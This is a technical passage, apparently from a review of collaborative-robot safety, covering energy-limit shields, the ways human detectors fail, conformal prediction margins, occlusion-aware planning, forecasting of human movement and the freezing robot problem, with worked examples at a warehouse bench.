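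If they overlap, SARA checks whether the arm could clamp the person against a table, a wall or another of its own links. It rules out clamping if the person cannot reach such a surface, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. It checks every point, not just the nearest, because one end of a link can swing towards the table while the other moves away. SARA treats body parts that might touch, such as two hands on a table, as a single thicker part with the stricter of their limits.

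Finally, SARA compares the arm's kinetic energy at the link that might make contact with a limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. It counts energy in all directions, so it doesn't need to know the exact angle of impact. These are some of the limits:

| Body part | Blunt, free or clamped | "Edge", free | "Edge", clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.2 J | 0.02 J |
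| Face | 0.11 J | 0.11 J | 0.02 J |

The "edge" is the corner of a tetrahedron, so it is closer to a point. The test arm has a reflected mass of about 4.3 kg, so 0.02 J corresponds to roughly 0.10 m/s and 0.375 J to roughly 0.42 m/s.

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary Schunk arm. They then replayed these movements in simulation and measured how much of its planned motion the arm completed with different controllers, compared with an arm that ignored people.

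| Controller | Blunt tool | Sharp tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stops if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceeds 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Stops just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Uses reflected mass, assuming a stationary person | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| SARA, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| SARA in full | 92.6% | 92.5% |

On the real arm with an "edge" tool, SARA achieved 93.7%, against 55.9% for the controller that stops before contact.

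Thumm and colleagues also drove the arm into a force-measuring device, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. No force exceeded its limit. They also had the arm strike a pendulum of varying mass, which never gained more energy than the shield allowed. These results show that SARA can limit the arm's energy. They don't establish that it can find a person reliably, because the researchers entered the body part's position by hand for the force tests. A separate force sensor triggered the response that limited lasting clamping forces.

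The guarantee depends on several assumptions. SARA needs a map of everything that could trap someone, so if a colleague leaves a pallet beside the bench and nobody adds it to the map, the shield may treat a hand in front of it as free. Thumm and colleagues also assume, as most PFL methods do, that people do not move into a harmful contact. Even if the robot arm is still, a 0.6 kg hand reaching out at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 J, twice SARA's limit for free contact with an "edge".

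Distinguishing free from clamped contact raised the blunt-tool score from 82.3% to 92.6%, although it should have made no difference because the energy limits for a blunt tool are the same for both. This gain is hard to explain, so the benefit of sorting contacts by type is less certain than it appears in the table.

### Sharp tools and the factor of 20

Thumm and colleagues say that safe forces can be up to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamping. Elsewhere, they apply the range of 5 to 20 times to impact speeds instead. The free-contact study they cite, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang and colleagues, 2024), doesn't directly support either figure. It reports only that the robot masses and speeds that caused injury were more than double those in the team's earlier clamping tests. The team declined to compare the forces because the sensors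 were different.

SARA's energy limits for the hand are 8 to 40 times higher in free contact than in clamping, depending on the sharp shape that touches it. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the same arm could move only about three to six times faster in free contact. That difference is still large enough to justify checking for clamping.

The experiments behind the sharp-tool limits used animal tissue. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) reports 351 clamping tests on pigs' dew claws, which stand in for human fingers, and 117 on chicken drumsticks. For free contact, Kirschner and colleagues ran 720 tests in which one pendulum struck a pig's foot or dew claw mounted on another. At speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the "edge" cut the skin in 16.7% of tests with the heavier simulated arm, and no other combination caused a cut. At speeds up to 2 m/s, the "edge" cut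 the skin in more than half.

Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) added 1,080 tests of glancing blows in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*. The glancing blows caused fewer injuries than head-on impacts, which suggests that limits based on head-on impacts are cautious. The researchers also note that the blunt-impact data in the 2025 standard do not cover edged or pointed objects.

Pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand, so the results may not carry over exactly. The blunt limits are also meant to prevent pain, whereas the sharp ones are meant to prevent visible injury. As an odd result, SARA allows a wedge to hit a free hand with 2.0 J but a blunt tool with only 0.49 J.

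### When to stop and when to allow contact

A robot can combine the two approaches by keeping its distance at high speed and slowing to a speed at which contact is safe when someone comes near. Bricher and Müller tested this with a KUKA arm on a screwdriving task, using a camera to choose a speed that suited the nearest body part. The system cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment, but they describe it as a feasibility study that is not ready for use.

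Slow contact is reasonable when the tool is blunt, the face is out of reach and the body part has room to recoil. The arm also needs a way to limit any force that continues after the impact.

With a sharp tool, the robot should stop before contact. Kirschner and colleagues report that, under ISO/TS 15066, robots should avoid sharp contact in all cases, and SARA's clamping limit allows so little speed that waiting would often take little longer. A learned policy can turn a blunt gripper into a sharp tool by picking up a metal sheet and swinging it edge first. Unless the controller can identify the part and its orientation, it should assume the robot is holding the sharpest part in the tray.

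The robot should also stop if it might touch a person's face, partly because the limits disagree. Zanella and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 0.10 m/s for a clamped face, which corresponds to about 0.03 J, roughly a quarter of the 0.11 J that SARA uses for a blunt tool. Doubling the permitted force would produce this difference, but Zanella and colleagues say the standard doesn't allow doubling for the face. SARA also uses 0.11 J for free contact between a sharp tool and the face, although that figure comes from blunt contact.

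At the bench, the arm could cross above the tray at about 0.6 m/s with an empty, blunt gripper, as long as the worker's head was out of reach and there was room for her hands underneath. The gripper could trap her fingers as it came down towards the tray, so it would have to slow to 0.16 m/s or wait until she moved her hands. If it was carrying a metal sheet, it should wait.

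## Uncertainty about whether a person is there, and where

The separation formula starts from a measured distance to a person. At the bench, that measurement comes from a detector, which is software that finds people in camera images, and the pallet blocks part of the camera's view. The detector can miss the worker, report someone who isn't there, put her in the wrong place or find her too late. The formula allows for only the last two of these failures.

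| Failure | Example at the bench | Where the formula allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced person | The detector puts the worker's hand 0.2 m too far away | Z_d, the error in the person's position |
| Late detection | The hand's position is correct but 0.2 s old | The reaction time, which lengthens S_h and S_r |
| Late detection | The hand is already inside the sensing field when the sensor responds | C, the intrusion distance |
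| False alarm | A coat on a trolley registers as a person | Nowhere; the arm slows for nobody |
| Missed person | The worker crouches and the detector reports no one | Nowhere |

A false alarm wastes time but does not directly reduce safety. But an integrator who tires of needless stops may make the detector less sensitive, and it will then miss more people.

A distance margin does not protect a person the detector misses. The controller slows the arm when the measured distance to a person falls below the protective separation distance, S_p, and every margin in the formula enlarges S_p. If the detector finds nobody, the controller has no distance to compare with S_p, so the arm runs at full speed however large S_p is.

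A brief miss has the same effect as a late detection. The formula can cover it with a longer reaction time, but the arm must then move more slowly. If the detector runs at 10 Hz and the integrator wants to tolerate three lost frames in a row, the reaction time grows by 0.3 s and the arm's permitted speed at 1.0 m falls from 0.56 to 0.03 m/s.

Detectors miss a person for several frames in a row more often than you would expect from their single-frame error rate. If the errors were independent, a detector that misses a person in 1% of frames would miss her in three consecutive frames only once in a million. But the usual causes, such as a pallet blocking the view or an odd posture, last for many frames. Bricher and Müller found that the recognition method they tested could not identify a human body in certain poses. That method would miss a worker for as long as she held such a pose.

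### What a confidence score means

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each person they report and discard reports that score below a threshold. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that someone is there only if the detector is calibrated, which means that its scores match how often it is right. For example, of 100 predictions made at 70% confidence, 70 should be correct (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, 2025). Neural networks are often miscalibrated and tend to be overconfident. Researchers have found object detectors miscalibrated even on data like their training data (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025).

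Calibration applies only to the boxes a detector reports, so even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss people. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes with a score of 0.9, and 90 of them contain a person. It is calibrated at that score whether it missed 5 other people or 500, because the people it missed have no score.

Riedlinger and colleagues trace this gap to training, which treats everything outside the labelled boxes as background and never requires the network to estimate how likely an apparently empty area is to be empty. They built a detector that makes this estimate from the density of objects it predicts across the image. Summing that density over a region gives the expected number of objects there, Λ, and the probability that no object is centred in the region is e^(−Λ). An expected number of 0.05 therefore gives about a 95% chance that the region is clear. They report good calibration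 on regions of street, indoor-robot and drone images.

A 5% chance that a person is present is far too high for the robot to move at full speed, but a controller could at least act on that estimate. The method captures randomness in the data, but it needs further techniques to recognise a scene unlike any in its training data. It also assigns probabilities only to regions of the image, so it gives none for the floor hidden behind the pallet.

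### Unfamiliar light and clothing

Engineers can correct a detector's scores by comparing them with outcomes on held-out data, but the correction applies only to similar data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that in new conditions a detector may give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones, and that the error can vary with the object's type, size and position in the image.

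More reliable confidence scores don't necessarily mean better detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another experiment, a detector tested on an unfamiliar driving dataset erred mostly by missing objects. Both research groups had set their thresholds on familiar data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that the scores of YOLO detectors, a fast single-stage family, stayed fairly reliable in bad weather, while those of two-stage and transformer-based detectors degraded more.

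Clothing is a particular concern in warehouses, where people wear reflective gear to be seen. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road, and published the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at any of three lighting levels when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. A Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. More light did not always help. When the dummy wore white, the Honda did not slow in the dark, slowed by 95% at 10 lux, and slowed by only 62% at 20 lux.

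IIHS could not explain the failures, and a car's braking system is very different from a camera above a bench. But when AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested high-visibility clothing at night, it also found effects ranging from improved avoidance to complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. A factory that changes its uniforms should probably test its detectors again.

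### Four detectors and their delays

Bricher and Müller compared four kinds of detector for their KUKA screwdriving arm, using the same depth camera and graphics processor for each.

| Detector | What it finds | Longest delay | Distance a person walks in that time | Depth error | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | A box around the person | 0.370 s | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
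| Body segmentation | The person's outline | 0.559 s | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Pose estimation | Joints | 0.305 s | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part segmentation | The outline of each body part | 0.812 s | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |

With a conventional laser scanner, the same job took 27.0 s, so only pose estimation and body-part segmentation achieved the full 15% saving. Without any sensor, the arm had to move slowly throughout and took 35.1 s.

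The slowest detector did as well as the fastest, although it had to slow the robot when the person was much further away. Bricher and Müller observed that pose estimation worked less well when something hid part of the body, which made the robot slow down more erratically. Its cycle times varied by 1.17 s, against 0.37 s for body-part segmentation. Erratic detection may therefore have added about as much time as half a second of extra delay. This is only a plausible reading, because the experiment had one test subject, one task and ten repetitions per method.

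The ranking could easily change at another workstation. The KUKA arm only slowed to a speed at which contact was acceptable, but the arm at the bench has to stop. If these delays replaced the bench's 0.15 s reaction time, the arm would have to stand still whenever the worker was within about 0.74 m with pose estimation, or 1.55 m with body-part segmentation.

The depth error limits in the table are also less conservative than they look. Bricher and Müller calculated each limit as the average error plus one standard deviation, which about one reading in six would exceed if the errors were normally distributed. The error also grows with distance from the camera, to more than 0.5 m for some body parts at 6 m.

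### Sizing the position margin

Conformal prediction gives a position margin a stated failure rate. It works with any tracker and doesn't assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. It does need a calibration set, a collection of cases that played no part in training and for which the true position is known, for instance from a motion-capture system. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record n estimates from the tracker and measure how far each one is from the true position.
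2. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, ε.
4. Calculate (1 − ε)(n + 1), round it up, and take the error with that rank. This is the radius of a sphere to draw around each new estimate.

Suppose 19 test readings of the worker's hand have errors of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18 and 31 cm. For a failure rate of 10%, the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the radius is the 18th smallest error, which is 18 cm. If the next error comes from the same source as these 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 18.

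For a failure rate of 5%, the rank is 19 and the radius is 31 cm. At the bench, adding 18 cm to the fixed margin would reduce the arm's permitted speed at 1.0 m from 0.56 to 0.38 m/s, and adding 31 cm would reduce it to 0.24 m/s. The further drop from 0.38 to 0.24 m/s is due to a single bad reading. For a failure rate of 1%, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 readings. A 1% rate requires at least 99 readings, and a 0.01% rate requires at least 9,999.

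A single radius is wasteful because a hand in plain view is easier to locate than one partly hidden by the pallet. Many trackers estimate their own uncertainty, so an engineer can divide each error by that estimate before sorting. If the chosen rank gives a ratio of 2.5, a visible hand with an estimated uncertainty of 3 cm gets a radius of 7.5 cm, and a half-hidden one with 12 cm gets 30 cm. The coverage holds even if the tracker's estimates are inaccurate, but accurate estimates make the margins more useful.

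The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change the statistics. A new uniform or a darker shift can break this condition. Even when it holds, the stated rate is an average. If the worker stands in 90% of frames and crouches in the rest, a margin that covers 95% of standing frames and only 45% of crouching ones still achieves 90% overall, but leaves her poorly protected whenever she bends down behind the pallet. The method also does not protect a person who goes undetected, because there is no position error to rank.

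### Camera tracking with an error bound

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a camera-based tracker and connected it to the SARA shield. The system locates 13 joints in two camera views, combines the views into three-dimensional positions and forecasts those positions over the next 0.4 s. Each joint gets a sphere at each forecast step, sized to contain the joint 99.99% of the time. The shield used these spheres as the person's reachable set and allowed no contact.

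On Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movement, the median sphere was 7.6 times smaller by volume than a sphere sized for movement at up to 2 m/s in any direction, with a radius of about 0.28 m instead of 0.55 m. The joints fell outside their spheres 0.016% of the time, above the intended 0.01%. The calibration data came from one person and the test data from another, so the two sets may not have been fully exchangeable.

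Calibration greatly reduced the failure rate. Without it, spheres sized from the network's own uncertainty estimates had a failure rate of 0.68%, 68 times the target.

At 25 frames per second, even a 0.01% failure rate means about nine failures an hour for each joint and forecast step. Thumm and colleagues also tested a stricter version whose guarantee covers all joints and steps of a forecast together. It cut the failure rate to 0.0001%, but its median sphere was more than four times as large, and its largest spheres were bigger than those based on the 2 m/s assumption.

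Most tracking failures are harmless because the robot is somewhere else at the time. To estimate how often one would be dangerous, the researchers placed the failed forecasts at random positions around a simulated robot. Four of 265 billion placements led to a dangerous failure. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures occur at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, just below the limit of 10⁻⁶ for performance level d.

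That result assumes that the person spends only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. Someone who stayed there for the whole hour would be exposed 26 times as long. If the danger rose in proportion, the bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, well over the limit. The researchers also excluded test data in which a joint moved faster than 2 m/s. They describe the failure rate as necessary but not sufficient for level d, partly because the system has no redundant hardware.

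The system has a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. When the monitor rejects an image, the tracker continues from its previous forecast. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the guarantee doesn't cover reused forecasts. The monitor distinguished ordinary images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, but a tiger is much easier to recognize as unfamiliar than a new safety vest. In the main evaluation, the monitor removed only 2 of 436 tracking failures.

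The method also assumes that exactly one person is always present, so it bounds that person's location but does not detect whether anyone is there or whether a second worker has walked in. In trials with a real Franka arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it.

### A learned monitor on a production line

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by detecting any solid object instead of recognising people. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used such a monitor in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, at a factory of the robot maker Neuromeka in South Korea. A two-armed robot inserted and soldered motor cables there for 5 hours and 10 minutes, finishing 108 motors with no fence while workers came and went.

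A LiDAR scanner at the corner of the workstation measured the scene, and software divided the space into 5 cm cubes. Ten times a second, a neural network estimated which cubes contained something other than the robot. The robot stopped if more than 0.1% of an inner zone was occupied. It slowed to 70% of its normal speed if only an outer zone, extending 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, exceeded that level.

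The 0.1% threshold filters out stray readings, but it also sets the smallest intrusion that can stop the robot. That is about nine cubes, or 1.1 litres, based on the published dimensions. A hand alone might come close to that volume.

The network learned to recognise obstacles from simulated boxes of random size, seen by a simulated scanner with noise and blocked views. After this training alone, it reported obstacles in empty space because the simulation lacked details such as cables and tubing. To address these false alarms, the team added less than eight minutes of real scans of the running robot with nobody nearby, and labelled all of the surrounding space as empty. No real person appeared in the training data, so the network's ability to detect one comes entirely from the simulation.

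The team replayed scans recorded during the production of ten motors with workers present. Because it raised fewer false alarms, the learned monitor would have added only 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a rule that stopped the robot at any reading within 0.2 m of the table. These figures measure needless delay, and the team published no corresponding rate of missed people.

In the slow-down zone, the faster arm carried at most 0.295 J, below SARA's limit of 0.49 J for a blunt blow to the hand. If the monitor missed a worker, the arm would meet them at full speed, carrying about 0.60 J, which exceeds that limit. One of the arms also holds a soldering iron, which is not a blunt tool. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype rather than a certified safety system.

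### Behind the pallet

When a worker is completely hidden, the robot has to account for the space its sensors cannot observe, because neither a better detector nor a larger margin helps.

*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that treats every hidden region as occupied. The filter outlines each hidden region, expands the outline at an assumed top speed and changes the robot's command unless a backup manoeuvre would stay clear of the expanding area. In a test with two small wheeled robots at a blind crossing, a filter that accounted only for visible obstacles reacted too late and the robots collided. With the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area before the other robot appeared, and still reached its goal.

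In the most crowded simulations, the same filter succeeded in 86% of trials with one robot model and 70% with another. The other trials ended in a collision or left the controller without a permissible command. The safety proof assumes that the robot still has a way out after each new observation, which apparently was not always true in dense crowds. The proof also covers only obstacles that stay within an assumed top speed. In these simulations that speed was 1.0 m/s, which is slower than a normal walk.

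Slowing near blind corners is a less demanding version of the same idea. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) places risk regions only along the edges of a hidden area, because an obstacle emerging there leaves the least time to react. A cart passing a row of shelves loses little by ignoring the middle of the area. At the bench, a two-dimensional map would mark both sides of the pallet but would not show a worker reaching over the top.

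An outside camera can cover the region hidden from the robot, so the robot doesn't have to guard against it. Bajrami and colleagues describe earlier work that combined several depth cameras into one map of a cell and used the map to set the robot's speed. A second view helps most when it differs from the first in angle or type of sensor, because two identical cameras may both miss a dark jacket in poor light. If the cameras disagree, the robot should act on whichever puts the person closer, though this causes more false alarms. Waiting for the slower camera also adds delay. Companies may also object to the cameras, and uncertainty about data protection was another reason Bajrami and colleagues struggled to recruit firms.

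A robot with a camera on its body can move to get a better view. In *OA-NBV* (2026), a mobile robot picks the reachable viewpoint that should show the most of a partly hidden person. The robot must have glimpsed the person first, so this method would help with the worker's hidden hands but not with someone wholly behind the pallet. In *Look as You Leap* (2025), a robot arm took a longer path above a wooden board to keep a seated person in view, and so detected him drinking from a bottle, which it missed on the shortest path.

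Moving to get a better view takes time, and the robot has to move slowly because it doesn't yet know who is there. What it learns also goes out of date. *Visibility-Aware Mobile Grasping in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that planners which keep to space they have already seen assume it hasn't changed since.

These four approaches work best together. The arm at the bench can treat the space behind the pallet as occupied until a camera shows that it is empty, then speed up until someone could have walked there unseen. If the nearest place from which someone could approach unseen is 3.2 m away, a person walking at 1.6 m/s needs 2 s to reach the pallet, so the arm has to slow down again after 2 s unless a camera has rechecked the space.

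## Uncertainty about what the person will do next

If someone moves the pallet, the bench camera has a clear view of the worker. She is 1.0 m from the arm, reading a label. The robot now has a good estimate of her position, but the arm needs a second or two to reach the fixture, and she may have moved by then.

### Possible movements and likely ones

The robot can allow for every movement a person could make by calculating her reachable set, as the SARA shield does. Or it can forecast where she will be, treating some future positions as more probable than others. A forecast relies on recordings of how people move or on a guess about where she is going.

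The reachable set of a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s grows to a radius of 0.88 m by the time an arm moving at 1 m/s has stopped, and to 3.2 m after 2 s. If she is reading a label, a forecast would put most of the probability within a step of where she stands.

The reachable set depends only on the person's starting position and a limit on her speed, so it still holds if she does something unusual, such as lunging for a falling part. A forecast is most likely to fail in those moments, when the robot most needs it.

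In camera-based tests by Thumm and colleagues, the much smaller forecast spheres failed to contain a joint about 32 times as often as the reachable set did. Movements above 2 m/s were excluded, so the reachable set's few misses presumably came from errors in the starting position.

Forecasting seems to add little accuracy over such a short time. After 0.4 s, the network's average error was 69 mm. In published tests on the same dataset, assuming the person holds still gave an error of 88 mm, though those tests typically scored more joints.

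Forecasts are more useful over longer periods. A person's reachable set is small enough to be useful while the arm brakes, but after 2 s it covers most of a workcell and doesn't help the robot choose between tasks. A forecast can still show that the person is probably leaving, so the arm may as well start on the tray nearest to her.

### Widening a forecast that fits badly

Many forecasts assume that a person is heading for a known goal by a fairly direct route. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave the robot a way to detect when that assumption fails. In their model, the probability that a person at position x takes action u is

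P(u | x) = e^(βQ(x, u)) / Σ e^(βQ(x, u′))

where the sum runs over every action u′ open to her. Q scores how well an action serves the presumed goal. For walking, it is minus the length of the step, minus the distance then left to the goal. If β is zero, every action is equally likely. If β is very large, she almost always takes the best one.

Economists and cognitive scientists usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly but looks irrational to a robot that has not detected the spill.

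The robot updates its belief about β each time the worker moves. Suppose the robot at the bench assumes she is heading for a shelf 2 m away, directly away from the arm. She moves in steps of 0.5 m, either towards the shelf, to one side or towards the arm. Q is −2.0 for a step towards the shelf, −2.56 for a step to either side and −3.0 for a step towards the arm. With β = 4, the probability is 81% for a step towards the shelf, 8.6% for a step to each side and 1.5% for a step towards the arm. With β = 0, each of the four steps has a probability of 25%.

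Suppose the robot starts with 90% belief in β = 4 and 10% in β = 0. If she steps towards the arm, the robot multiplies its belief in each β by the probability of that step under that β, which gives 0.9 × 0.0149 = 0.0134 for β = 4 and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for β = 0. Dividing each product by their total gives new beliefs of 35% and 65%. The forecast for her next step then changes as follows.

| Her first step | Belief in β = 4 afterwards | Chance that her next step is towards the arm |
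|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90% | 3.8% |
| Towards the shelf | 97% | 2.3% |
| To one side | 76% | 7.3% |
| Towards the arm | 35% | 17% |

The update spreads the forecast over more directions without identifying her new goal, so the robot keeps further away. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β. Between observations, they let the belief drift back towards an even spread, so that older movements counted for less.

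They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them beside a simulated quadcopter, comparing their method with robots whose β stayed fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive robot generally kept further away from them than either of the others and also arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept about as far away as the others did but finished several seconds faster. Constant caution therefore did not make the robot safer here. The recorded people could not react to the robot, though, and a motion-capture system measured their positions far more precisely than a factory camera would.

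A successor, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), keeps a joint probability distribution over β and the person's goal, both of which may change over time. It estimates the forecast from many samples computed in parallel on a graphics processor, which makes it fast enough for real-time use. It needs no training data.

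Neither method can respond to an unexpected movement before it begins. In the example, the robot estimated only a 3.8% chance of a step towards the arm until she took one. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.5 m in a quarter of a second, so the robot still needs to keep far enough away that the first unexpected movement doesn't cause a collision.

### Three rules for acting on a forecast

The robot also needs a rule for turning a forecast into a decision. Suppose the worker has stayed at the bench and the arm must pass in front of her. At full speed the pass takes 1 s, but the arm could not always stop in time if she stepped into its path. A slower pass takes 1.8 s and always leaves the arm enough distance to stop.

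The forecast gives a 98% chance that she stays where she is and a 2% chance that she turns towards the arm. If one turn in 20 would lead to contact at full speed, the chance of contact is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1% per pass.

| Rule | Test for the fast pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Contact is possible | Slow pass |
| Probability bound of 1% | 0.1% is below the bound | Fast pass |
| Probability bound of 0.01% | 0.1% is above the bound | Slow pass |
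| Expected cost, with a contact priced at 10 minutes | Expected loss of 0.6 s, saving of 0.8 s | Fast pass |
| Expected cost, with a contact priced at 1 hour | Expected loss of 3.6 s, saving of 0.8 s | Slow pass |

The worst-case rule does not use the forecast, so an error in the forecast cannot make the arm go too fast. But the rule adds 0.8 s to each pass, or about 13 minutes over 1,000 passes, even if she never turns round.

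A probability bound uses the forecast, but someone must choose the bound. Fisac and colleagues used 1% in their demonstration and left the choice in other settings to designers or operators. At the bench, a 1% bound would still allow the fast pass if the worker were five times as likely to turn as the robot estimated.

The risk allowed on each pass also adds up over a shift. An arm that makes a pass every 29 s completes about 1,000 in eight hours. If the chance of contact is bounded at 1 in 10,000 per pass, the arm could cause up to 0.1 expected contacts per shift, or one every ten shifts. If the passes were independent, the chance of at least one contact in a shift could be as high as 9.5%. Most passes would probably carry less risk than the bound allows, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

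If every contact counted as a dangerous failure, an arm making 125 passes an hour would need to keep the probability of contact below about 1 in 125 million per pass to stay within the hourly limit for performance level d. Conformal prediction would need about 125 million test cases to support that bound directly.

Fisac and colleagues estimate the risk of a whole path as the highest risk at any one moment. If a path has ten moments with a 1% risk each, their estimate is 1%, although the true figure could be as high as 10%. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, but argue that the robot can replan as the danger grows. That argument is weaker for a heavy arm that needs half a second to stop.

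The expected-cost rule multiplies each outcome's probability by its cost. At the bench, it chooses the fast pass if a contact is rated as less bad than 800 s of lost time, so the decision depends on how somebody weighs an injury against lost time. Savings of a fraction of a second, repeated all day, can then outweigh a rare but serious harm to one person.

The rule is easier to defend when all the options are already safe. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025), the robot chooses the task predicted to slow it down least, given what the worker is doing. A separate safety system still slows the arm when the worker comes close, so a bad forecast wastes time but does not remove her protection.

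Any threshold can make the robot switch back and forth when the forecast keeps crossing it. *When to Act* (2026), which deals with assistive robots, uses a higher confidence threshold for starting to help than for stopping, and has the robot ignore further changes for a short time after each switch. For an arm moving near people, that pause should apply only to speeding up, because a robot that has just resumed its task cannot safely ignore a worker who turns round.

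*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes that the robot pick an action whose safety margin stays positive after allowing for uncertainty, and use a predefined fallback if it finds no such action.

### How caution can freeze a robot

If no action ever passes the test, the robot never leaves its fallback. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010, in work on robots moving through crowds. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, quote the original definition, in which "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" once the surroundings become complex enough. The argument runs as follows:

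1. The robot takes a path only if the forecast risk of hitting someone stays below a limit.
2. Forecasts widen as they look further ahead, because people are not fully predictable.
3. The robot forecasts each person separately and assumes that nobody will react to it.
4. With enough people, or over a long enough time, the forecasts together cover every way forward.
5. No path passes the test, so the robot stays where it is.
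6. Standing still doesn't make anyone more predictable, so the robot reaches the same decision again for as long as the people remain.

Reachable sets can fill the space quickly. In a crowd of 0.55 people per square metre, each person has about 1.8 m² of floor, the area of a circle with a radius of 0.76 m. A reachable set whose radius grows at 1.6 m/s covers that area in less than half a second.

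Better forecasts would weaken the second premise, but *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that they are not enough. Even if the robot knew everyone's path exactly, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would leave it no gap, and enough people with fixed paths would fill any floor. In one run in a university cafeteria, a robot that did not expect people to make room took such a wide detour that it hit a wall.

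Trautman blames the third premise, because people in crowds constantly adjust to each other. The row may open up once the person at the end notices the robot. Trautman's planner therefore predicts the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming they all try to avoid a collision. In a study of 488 cafeteria runs, a planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The best planner performed about as well as a human driving the robot remotely, at densities near one person per square metre.

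Freezing also has milder forms. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, even though it did not stop. They describe a person and a robot approaching a doorway wide enough for both. If the robot assumes that the person will walk straight through the middle, it makes needless manoeuvres to avoid them. If it assumes that they will be as flexible at the door as in an open room, it may rush for the gap. Sun and colleagues propose forecasting how each side's willingness to give way changes during the encounter, but they support this with only this one simulated case.

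Even without a crowd, the same reasoning can badly slow an arm working beside one person, as happened in Parma and colleagues' simulations when the arm could not leave its path.

### Relying on people to make room

People do make room for robots, but a robot that relies on this makes them share the duty to yield. The worker at the bench may have her back turned or her hands full, or she may not know that the robot's plan depends on her moving. Fisac and colleagues place the duty on the robot, which plans without assuming that people will cooperate.

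Trautman recognises part of the problem and rejects a model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. In his joint model, the robot's plan assumes cooperation at first, but the robot goes around a person once their movements show they are not giving way.

The weak point is the delay before the robot detects that the worker is not making room. If this takes 0.5 s, and the robot relies on her to make room until then, the effect is the same as adding 0.5 s to its reaction time. By the separation formula, the arm at the bench would then have to stand still whenever she was within 1.29 m.

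Other researchers have tried to rely less on people cooperating with the robot. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) describes a robot that continually estimates whether a person is concerned about the danger and uses that estimate to calculate the chance of a collision. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who could box the robot in and steers it away early from the area where that could happen. This reduces freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre without assuming cooperation, but an arm bolted to a bench has fewer possible detours.

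A forecast that includes people's reactions to the robot has to change whenever the robot changes its plan. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot makes a plan, simulates how people would respond, resizes its error margins to match and plans again. The reliability of those margins depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones, and the method was tested only in simulation.

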